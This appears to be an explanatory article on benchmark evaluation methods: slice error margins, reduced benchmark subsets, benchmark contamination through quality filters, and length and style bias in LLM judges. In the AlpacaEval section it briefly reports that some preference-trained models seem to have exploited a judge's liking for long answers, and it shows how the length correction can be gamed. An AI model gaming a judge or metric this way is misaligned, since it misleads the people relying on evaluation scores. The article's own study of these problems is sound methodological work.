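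Low accuracy can also come from faulty questions. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) describes HellaSwag items with nonsensical text, and others with no good ending or several good ones. In the toolkit paper's example, a man sits on a roof to remove shingles. He pulls up roofing in the correct ending, but one of the "wrong" endings, in which he rips off tiles, seems just as sensible. Somebody should read the items in the bucket with the lowest accuracy before attributing the errors to the model.

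In another of the paper's demonstrations, Simig and colleagues found a cause as well as a correlation. A translation model did worse on texts with more sentences, and sometimes left whole sentences out. The model had been trained on single sentences, but the software was passing it entire texts. When the researchers split the texts and translated one sentence at a time, much of the difference disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because changing the suspected cause changed the result.

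### The error in a small slice

If a model has accuracy a on n items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n )

At an accuracy of 70%, this gives:

| Items in the slice | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1 point |

A score of 70% on 200 items is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from 64% to 76%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the margin is unreliable for fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets all 20 items in a slice right, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range of 84% to 100%.

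Comparing two models on the same items reduces the error in the measured difference, because both models answer the same easy and hard questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between the models question by question. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 65% on the same 200 items. Treating the scores as independent gives the 5-point difference a standard error of 4.7 points. If A alone is right on 10% of the items and B alone on 5%, the paired standard error is 2.7 points.

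### Confirming a weak slice on new items

A search through many slices will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a team checks 100 separate slices of 200 items each, and the model's true accuracy is 70% on every one. The worst slice would still score about 62% on average, but on 200 new items of the same kind it would average 70%. The team should therefore search one half of its data and measure the slices it finds on the other half.

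*SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, works this way:

1. Split the data into a search part and a validation part.
2. Find suspicious slices in the search part.
3. For each one, draw 1,000 random subsets of the validation part with the same size and mix of labels, and count how many give a result at least as extreme as the slice's.
4. Correct for the number of slices tested.

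*SubROC* corrects for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that stays valid when slices overlap. They often do, since long texts tend to have deep parse trees. A team could use the simpler Bonferroni correction, but 1,000 random subsets can't give a p-value much below 0.001, so at a 5% level the team could test at most about 50 slices. It's better to test only the few most suspicious slices on the second half.

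Slice Finder, a tool described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), uses a method called α-investing, which depends on the order of the tests. The method starts with a small allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each discovery adds to it. This works well when the most suspicious slices are tested first.

The size of a slice matters as much as the model's score on it. In a census-data example from *FreaAI* (2021), a model was right on 68.8% of a slice of 122 people and 79.7% of a slice of 8,538. The larger slice was much stronger evidence of a real weakness, even though the model did better on it.

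A slice that passes the second test is probably a real weak spot in that dataset, but the feature it is named for may not cause the errors. The long items in both halves might all come from one badly edited source, for example. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), people looked at groups of images picked out by algorithms and wrote down what they thought the model got wrong. Hypotheses that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct, and for 30% of the groups all three people gave different explanations. To find out whether a feature matters, the team needs to edit it or collect new examples that vary only that feature, as with a suspected shortcut.

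### Small subsets that replace a full benchmark

The simplest way to evaluate a model on fewer questions is to draw them at random. Choosing them by a text feature can improve on this, but usually not by much. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are short, and model A's accuracy differs by 40 points between short and long items. If model A is tested on 200 random items and scores about 70%, the standard error is 3.2 points. Using exactly 100 short and 100 long items reduces it to 2.9, so this method could match the random sample's precision with about a fifth fewer items. Most features would help less because they separate accuracy by less than 40 points.

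*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) found a similar limit when choosing whole datasets by their measured properties. The chosen datasets preserved model rankings better than random ones did for time-series classification, but only slightly better for recommender systems, because the available features didn't capture what separated the models.

Most current methods therefore use earlier models' answers instead of text features. *Anchor Points* groups questions that the same models tend to get right or wrong, keeps one from each group and weights it by the size of the group. Other methods use *item response theory*, which comes from research on school and psychological tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination d, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a right answer is

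p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − b)))

A question's information about ability is d²p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly and d is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones, so questions close to the model's level are the most useful. With d = 1, a question at the model's level has p = 0.5 and information 0.25. A question four units easier has p = 0.98 and information 0.018, so it would take about 14 of them to provide as much information.

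*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used item response theory to estimate accuracy on MMLU's 14,000 questions from only 100. Some methods choose each question based on the model's earlier answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites reductions of up to 90% in the number of questions, but notes that these methods usually need a question bank with known difficulties, which a new benchmark may not have.

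#### Measured errors

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared seven methods on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, they found these average differences from the full score, in percentage points:

| Method | 2% of questions | 10% of questions | 50% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 |
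| Random | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 |

Random selection matched or beat two well-known methods, but it occasionally fails badly. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a random subset with too many hard questions lowers all their scores, and testing more models doesn't average out the error. Ling and colleagues' method, BestRand, first runs a few cheap models on a small pool of questions drawn at random from the benchmark. It then draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool.

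A shift that changes all models' scores equally doesn't change their order, so a team that only wants to know which model is better should check directly whether the subset ranks models correctly. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures the smallest gap between two models that a subset ranks correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no selection method reached 80% for models less than 3.5 points apart. With 250 questions, the methods could generally do so for models 2 points apart, and random selection did about as well as the others.

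Those limits matter most when comparing similar models. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for a 25-question subset to rank reliably. Yauney and colleagues also chose subsets from one half of each benchmark and tested them on the other. Subsets chosen from all subjects together did almost as well on the unseen half, while those chosen separately for each subject did slightly worse.

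Rank correlations can hide such problems. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026), which also uses information about which wrong option a model picks, reached a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the full ranking from 41 questions, about one in 770. That is impressive for so few questions, but roughly 7.5% of pairs were still in the wrong order, and these are likely to be the models that are closest together.

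#### Stronger models than the subset was built for

The largest errors appear when a team tests a model that is better than those used to choose the questions. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, chose 10% of the questions in each of seven benchmarks using 30 earlier models. Their own method, mRMR++, picks questions that predict the total score without duplicating each other, then estimates the total with a regression. They tested it on models similar to the earlier ones. They also repeated the selection using only models from the weaker half, and tested the result on the strongest 30%:

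| Method | Typical error, similar models | Typical error, stronger models | Pairs misordered, similar | Pairs misordered, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.9 points | 11.4 points | 8% | 24% |
| Item response theory | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
| Random | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| Random with correction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

The best method for familiar models was one of the worst for stronger ones. It favours medium-difficulty questions, and a much stronger model may answer nearly all of them correctly. Its regression also pulls predictions towards the earlier models' scores. The performance of random selection hardly changed because it doesn't use the earlier models.

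The correction in the last row comes from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. It predicts the new model's answers to the missing questions from earlier models' answers, then adjusts for the errors those predictions make on the questions the new model did answer. It consistently beat a plain average over randomly chosen questions, but only modestly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods fail when developers need them most, with new models of unknown ability.

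A carefully chosen subset therefore suits repeated checks on similar models, such as versions saved during one training run. For a new and possibly stronger model, a random sample of several hundred questions is safer. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) cut the number of tokens needed by more than 80% by considering how many each question uses. Selecting this way may favor short questions and answers, which use fewer tokens, so the team should compare the subset's lengths with the full set's.

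### What to publish with the score

A team should publish its selection rule in enough detail for others to reproduce it, including each feature's cutoff and the program that measured it. For each slice, the team should list the number of items, their share of the test, and each model's accuracy. It should also report each model's overall accuracy on both the full set and the selected set. If running every model on the full set is impractical, running a few models on both sets will show how much the selection changes the scores.

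Each score also needs a margin of error, which depends on what the score is meant to estimate. A 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which covers a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which covers the wider population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov. If a model answers all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, and gets 40% right, that score has no sampling error as a measure of benchmark accuracy but a standard error of 2.3 percentage points as an estimate of generalized accuracy. NIST recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they mean.

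Readers can use the slice scores to calculate a total for their own mix of requests. If 90% of someone's requests are short, model A would score 86% for them and model B 78.5%, a wider gap than on either of the two tests.

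## When the training filter and the test reward the same feature

A team that selects its training data by the same feature its test rewards can be misled by the test score, even if it also reports slice scores and margins of error. Suppose the team fine-tunes a chatbot on the longest answers in its collection, then scores the chatbot with a language model that rates long answers higher. The chatbot will write longer answers and score higher, whether or not the answers are more useful.

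As a rough approximation,

change in score = a × (change in ability) + b × (change in the feature)

where a and b are the weights the test gives to each. If the judge in effect adds 5 points for every extra 100 words, a filter that makes answers 200 words longer raises the score by 10 points without any gain in ability. The score alone can't show how much of a rise came from each source. The team needs a test for which b is zero, or a separate estimate of b.

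This overlap matters most for two features: how closely a text resembles benchmark questions, and how long an answer is.

### Leaked benchmark questions

People post exam questions, solutions and whole test sets online, so web data contain some benchmark items. *Contamination* is the presence of such items in training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may repeat the answer without solving the problem.

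*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. A model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks when fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% when fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks. Benchmark items made up 27% of the second training set, far more than web text is likely to contain.

A quality filter can unintentionally make leaked test items more common in training data. Godey, Antoun and colleagues tested this in *GAPERON* (2025) while building a family of French-English models. They took 15 questions from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) and 10 from GPQA, and put each question and its solution in a separate document. They mixed these 35 documents with 99,965 pages from FineWeb and ranked all 100,000 with four quality classifiers.

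The DCLM classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked benchmark items high, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, which learned from a language model's grades for general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, didn't noticeably favour them. The results probably differ because the classifiers learned to recognise different features. DCLM's good examples were mostly questions or instructions followed by clear answers, which look much like a benchmark item with its solution.

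A filter makes leaked items denser in the training data when it keeps a larger share of them than of all documents. Suppose 100 of a million documents are leaked items, or one in 10,000. A filter that keeps the top 5% leaves 50,000 documents. If all 100 leaked items survive, they make up one in 500, which is 20 times as dense. A random 5% would contain about five. Repeating the best pages multiplies the exposure. Under a rule like the Olmo developers' example, which includes the top 5% seven times, each surviving item would appear seven times in the training data unless another step removed it.

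Keeping 5% of the text can make leaked items at most 20 times as dense. A result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true survival rate as low as 87%, which would make them about 17 times as dense. The test documents were unusually tidy. A real leak might sit in the middle of a forum thread or between adverts, where a classifier could rank it lower. The MMLU questions also came from only five subjects.

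#### Matches in OLMo's training data

Godey and colleagues also searched the training data of OLMo-1 and OLMo-2 for the exact text of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in OLMo-1's data and 24% in OLMo-2's. OLMo-2's developers used text filtered with the DCLM classifier, while OLMo-1's used a different classifier.

The increase is consistent with the filter having concentrated leaked items, but it doesn't prove this, because the two datasets also differ in other ways. A match isn't always a leak, since some MMLU questions begin with wording as common as "Which of the following statements is true?", which could also come from an unrelated quiz. The search also misses leaked questions with slightly different formatting. The DCLM dataset did contain at least one real leak, from an educational website that had reproduced a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering section,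 with answers and explanations.

If leaks explained much of OLMo-2's performance, it should do unusually well on the matched questions. It did do better on them, but so did the other models:

| Model | Matched minus unmatched questions, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.4 |
| EuroLLM 9B | +6.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B | +6.2 |
| Gaperon 8B | +6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | +3.9 |
| Lucie 7B | +3.8 |

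OLMo-2's advantage on questions found in its own training data was ordinary. The matched questions may simply be easier, or they may be so widespread online that every developer collected them. Godey and colleagues hadn't removed benchmark items from their own data either, partly because they expected comparisons with models whose developers hadn't done so. A version of Gaperon that they deliberately trained on benchmark test questions, both matched and unmatched, still had a gap of 8.5 points, which also counts against reading the gap as a measure of leakage.

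### Benchmark-like text without the questions

Removing every leaked item would still leave text that resembles the benchmark. Nait Saada and colleagues found that text selected by quality classifiers moves closer to benchmark datasets in embedding space, for several different sets of good examples. This isn't surprising, because developers often choose their filters by comparing benchmark scores, which tends to favour filters that select exam-like text.

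*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* deliberately matches training data to benchmarks. Its method, BETR, computes embeddings for benchmark questions and for a sample of 10 million web pages. It ranks the pages by their similarity to each question, and a page's score depends on its best rank for any question. BETR then trains a fast classifier to predict which pages are in the top 10% and uses it to score the whole pool. It uses only the benchmarks' training questions, not the test questions.

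The paper used two groups of benchmarks: ten common ones, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and 39 others. These are average scores for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Selection | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Matched to the ten | **66.5** | 44.2 |
| Matched to the 39 | 65.0 | **46.4** |

Of the three datasets, the one matched to the ten common benchmarks gave the best score on those ten and the worst on the rest. A developer who reported only the scores on those ten would call it the best dataset.

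Leaked test questions don't explain the gain. In a smaller experiment, removing pages that overlapped with test questions lowered the average on the ten benchmarks only from 62.5 to 62.3. Even the highest-ranked pages were only moderately similar to any benchmark question.

Matching the training text to a single benchmark made the trade-off larger. A model trained on text matched to HellaSwag scored 61.5 on HellaSwag but 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing would give 25. A model trained on text matched to MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU but 50.8 on HellaSwag.

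#### Matching only the words

A filter can raise scores by matching something as simple as word frequency. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* measures how well the word frequencies in a training collection fit those in a benchmark. If Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the share of the training collection's, the measure is

−Σ Q(w) log P(w)

A lower value means a closer fit. Like Klakow's older method, the paper's filter drops the documents that most worsen the fit. It does not use word order or meaning.

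The filter kept the 20% of FineWeb-Edu that best fit seven target tasks. A 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on that text averaged 64.6% on those tasks, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on a random sample. On four other tasks, the averages were 45.6% and 44.9%, a difference not much larger than the variation between training runs.

The scoring method may help explain this. In these tests, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, and training on the benchmark's vocabulary changes those probabilities. The paper also checked for leaked benchmark text. On the DCLM dataset, the filter raised the target score by 4.1 points. A new selection that excluded documents sharing a run of 13 words with a benchmark still raised it by 3.4 points.

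### Whether the gain transfers

A defender of benchmark-like text can reply that it teaches something useful, because science questions with worked answers contain scientific knowledge and practice at answering questions should help with other questions too.

BETR's results partly support this. The 39 benchmarks had no overlap with the ten common ones, yet training on text matched to the 39 raised the average on the ten from 63.3, without filtering, to 65.0. Variety seemed to matter, since in smaller tests matching one to five benchmarks made little difference to performance on the ten, while adding more steadily improved it. But both groups consist largely of short tasks with a fixed right answer, so a gain on either is weak evidence that the model has become better at explaining a subject or writing a letter.

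Godey and colleagues supplied a more extreme test. They continued training Gaperon on a mixture of ordinary data and benchmark items, test questions included, drawn from more than 40 benchmarks. They then tested it on four benchmarks that they had left out of the mixture. The columns show the share of the mixture that came from benchmarks:

| Test | Before | 8% | 16% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
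| CareQA (healthcare questions) | 39.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| PROST (physical reasoning) | 32.8 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| ANLI (inference) | 40.5 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Training on the test questions didn't reduce performance on the held-out tests, which is somewhat surprising. But only CareQA improved a lot, and it is the closest of the four to the training mixture, because MMLU, which is in the mixture, also has multiple-choice questions on medicine. The model may have learned medical facts or how to answer multiple-choice questions. Asking the same questions without answer options would help distinguish the two.

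The extra training included the test questions, yet it raised Gaperon's MMLU score only from 52.0% to 64.9%. Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text in the mixture kept the model from fully memorising the questions. When benchmark items made up more than 75% of the mixture, the model did memorise them, but its scores collapsed if the test's formatting differed slightly from the training data's.

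Benchmark-like text has some value, but the size of a benchmark gain is a poor guide to how much of it will transfer to other tasks. Gains transfer better when the training text is selected to match many different benchmarks rather than a few, and they are most likely to transfer to tasks that resemble those benchmarks.

#### Benchmark scores against writing quality

Godey and colleagues designed their classifier to avoid favouring benchmark-like text, and their models did poorly on benchmarks. Before training on test questions, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on six English benchmarks, compared with 77.7% for OLMo-2 7B and 76.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

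Gaperon did better when judged on its writing. Godey and colleagues gave several models the openings of news stories, book summaries, children's stories and scientific abstracts, and had Llama 3.3 70B judge the continuations. The judge clearly preferred Gaperon on both French collections. It also rated Gaperon above OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 on the scientific abstracts, although Gaperon had trailed both on science benchmarks. Raising the share of benchmark questions in the training data to 50% lowered the grades for coherence, style and originality by about half a point each on a five-point scale, but hardly changed the grade for grammar.

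These results are good evidence that benchmark scores and judged writing quality don't always match, but weaker evidence that Gaperon writes better, because the judged test has the same kind of overlap that Godey and colleagues were trying to avoid. Their classifier was trained on grades from Llama 3.1 70B, which were based partly on coherence and grammar. The judge was a later Llama model that also graded coherence and grammar. If both models tend to score a certain style of prose higher, the classifier would have selected text in that style and the judge would have given it higher grades.

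It is also unclear whether the classifier caused the low benchmark scores. In a controlled comparison on five benchmarks, small models trained on the top 10% of pages ranked by Godey and colleagues' classifier scored about as well as those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The full-size models differed in many other ways, including the amount of training text and the software.

### Training on the longest answers

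Length is easier to measure than resemblance to a benchmark, and the training filter and the test can both reward it when a language model grades another model's answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them.

They compared the model trained on long answers with one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had carefully chosen and written. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on long answers won 46.3% of the comparisons, lost 28.3%, and tied the rest.

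GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so Zhao and colleagues looked for evidence that length wasn't the reason:

- **Equal lengths.** The two models wrote answers of similar length, so length can't explain the win over LIMA. Zhao and colleagues also forced two models trained on other Alpaca data to write more, and the judge still preferred the model trained on long answers.
- **Human readers.** In 425 comparisons with a model trained on all of Alpaca, people preferred the long-answer model 71% of the time. Zhao and colleagues had asked them to ignore length.
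- **Longer limits.** Letting their best model write up to twice as much increased its average length by 38%, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test, went from 7.88% to 7.83%.

The comparison with LIMA is the most convincing. Forcing a model to write past its normal stopping point is a poor control because the extra text is likely to be padding. People asked to ignore length may still be influenced by it.

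The models ranked differently on factual tests. On a group of question-answering benchmarks, the LIMA model averaged 55.9%, compared with 53.1% for Llama 2 before fine-tuning. The model trained on the longest answers improved on Llama 2 by only about one point. The judge therefore preferred the model that did worse on the factual tests. Since the two models' answers were of similar length, something other than length or accuracy on those benchmarks must have influenced the judge.

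Formatting may be a feature that both the training filter and the test reward. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the 1,000 long answers, with a prompt that suggested adding detail and bullet points. A model trained on the rewritten answers won 6.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, up from 3.2%, although its answers were slightly shorter. Its score on the factual benchmarks also rose, to 56.4%, so the rewriting seems to have improved more than appearance. These results don't show how much of the higher win rate came from appearance and how much from other improvements.

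### Correcting win rates for length

AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions, then uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The score is the *win rate*, the average probability that the judge prefers the new model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change this score. The baseline model's standard answers score 50% against themselves by definition. Asking the model to be as concise as possible lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

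Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from three parts:

log-odds of winning = model + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction

The *model* part is the difference between the new model and the baseline. The *instruction* part lets a model be relatively better at some instructions than at others. The length difference is the new answer's length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The function tanh flattens out for large values, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The weight φ, which the regression estimates separately for each model, measures how much length affects the judge.

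The method calculates the corrected win rate by setting the length part to zero and recalculating the prediction. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline but writes answers one standard deviation longer. If φ = 1, the length part is tanh(1) = 0.76, and the predicted win rate is 68%. Without the length part, it is 50%.

After the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same prompts. Some of the remaining difference may reflect real differences in quality, because a very concise answer can leave out something useful. But asking for detail still raised other models' win rates. Claude 2.1's rose from 25.3% to 30.3%, which put it level with an older version of GPT-4 that had been five points ahead.

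The correction also moved the older GPT-4 up 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models that wrote long answers fell eight. Many of the open models that lost the most had been trained on human or automatic preferences. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for length, though the rankings don't show whether their developers intended it.

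Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Agreement with people's votes is also an imperfect test, because people can prefer long answers too.

#### When the correction fails

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. One of the paper's own models wrote answers that were on average 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it started from, and the paper questions whether its corrected win rate was reliable. If every answer is longer, the data can't show whether the judge preferred the answers for their length or their content. A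 filter that removes every counterexample creates the same problem, and the paper proposes a similar remedy, which is to prompt the model to write some shorter answers.

A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The regression then attributed the losses to short length and predicted a high win rate at equal lengths. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

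### Style on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their own question. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) applied a similar regression to these votes. When it controlled for length and formatting such as headings, bold text and lists, the ranking of models changed. People's votes therefore depended partly on presentation, as the choices of model judges do.

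*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later extended the controls to emoji and emotional tone. It cautions that the analysis is observational, so a positive tone might go with better answers for reasons the regression doesn't account for. Removing the effect of tone would then also remove some of the effect of real quality. Scale AI's public leaderboard, which is also based on people's preferences, uses style control too (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025).

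These controls cover only features that someone has thought to measure, but a developer can train directly on preferences. In April 2025, Arena disclosed that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference. In the statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also changed its rules and promised to add the publicly released version. The main problem for leaderboard readers was that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

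#### Judges and reward models since 2025

A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers during training, and developers train the chatbot to earn higher scores. The reward model has usually learned from examples of which answers people prefer. If it and the final judge both favour long answers, the training and the test reward the same feature even when nobody has selected data by length. Zhao and colleagues cite research from 2023 that found a strong correlation between length and reward. As one remedy, Dubois and colleagues describe training the reward model to predict length separately, so that its quality score depends less on length.

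Correcting for length hasn't settled whether model judges reward the right things. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) compared model judges' preferences with more concrete measures of whether a chatbot behaves as intended, and found no correlation. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) still lists style bias in model-based evaluation as a risk, but it relies on the same finding, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

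Most of the precise figures, such as the swing from 22.9% to 64.3%, come from GPT-4 Turbo and other 2024 judges. Newer judges may be more or less sensitive to length. A team can measure its own judge's bias in an afternoon by having one model answer a few hundred questions in brief, normal and detailed versions. The three versions need to contain the same facts, since otherwise the judge may have good reason to prefer the longer one.

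### Checking a gain

#### Before training

A team can repeat Godey and colleagues' experiment on its own filter for very little money. It hides benchmark items in a sample of 100,000 pages and counts how many of those items pass the cutoff. Adding questions and answers that aren't from any benchmark shows whether the filter favours the question-and-answer format in general. If the filter keeps 5% of pages but 80% of the benchmark items, leaked items will be 16 times as common in the training data as they were before filtering.

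Searching for exact matches removes only some leaks, and the filter concentrates the rest. Suppose a million documents contain 100 leaked items, and the team finds and deletes 80 of them. If the filter then keeps 5% of the documents, the remaining 20 leaked items could all be among those kept. They would make up one in 2,500 documents, four times the original density.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough search of the data used after pretraining. Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations, so NVIDIA's developers had a language model examine the most likely matches between training examples and benchmark questions. The model classified each pair as a leak, such as a paraphrase or a revealed answer, or as harmless, such as a pair that shared only a style. The developers removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data, linked to 6% of the questions across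 30 benchmarks. Keeping the harmless pairs makes sense for training, but a dataset without leaks can still contain a lot of text that resembles the benchmarks.

#### Leaked and clean items

After training, the team should score the matched and unmatched test items separately. As the MMLU results show, the gap means little until the team compares it with other models' gaps:

estimated effect of leaks = this model's gap − average gap of comparison models

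Godey and colleagues searched OLMo-2's training data for HellaSwag items taken from the how-to site WikiHow and found exact matches for 19% of them. OLMo-2 1B scored 4.3 points higher on the matched items than on WikiHow items overall. For seven other models, the difference ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 points, averaging 1.6. Subtracting that average gives an estimated effect of 2.7 points on the matched items, or about half a point across all the items searched for.

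The estimate will be too low if the comparison models also saw the leaked items. If the team can afford it, a better comparison is to retrain the same model without the matched documents.

#### Other sources and formats

Testing models on text from a different source can show how much of a lead depends on familiar text. HellaSwag contains some items from WikiHow, whose pages are common in web data, and others based on descriptions of videos. Gemma 2 2B led the 1.5-billion-parameter Gaperon by 24 points on the WikiHow items but by only 14 on the video items. Part of that 10-point difference may come from Gemma being stronger on practical instructions rather than from familiarity, but the smaller lead is the safer guide to how the models would compare on new text.

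Changing the format of a test is easier than finding new material. The team can remove the answer options, reorder them, or have people rewrite exam questions as ordinary requests. A model that knows the subject should score almost as well after these changes. If a filter raises the model's score by five points on the exam version but only one on the rewritten version, most of the gain depends on the format. New, unpublished questions are better still, and the team should include some tasks that it never used to choose the filter.

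#### Holding the feature constant

For a filter based on word frequency or page length, the team can compare the result with a random sample matched on that feature, as with a readability cutoff. This doesn't work for the longest-answers rule, which takes all the longest answers and leaves none of the same length to sample.

In that case, the team has to control length in the test. It can ask both models for answers of 100 to 150 words, discard pairs whose lengths differ by more than 10%, and have people check the facts in the rest. It should also report how many pairs it discarded. If one model can't keep to the limit, the remaining pairs will come mostly from questions with naturally short answers, and the comparison will apply only to those.
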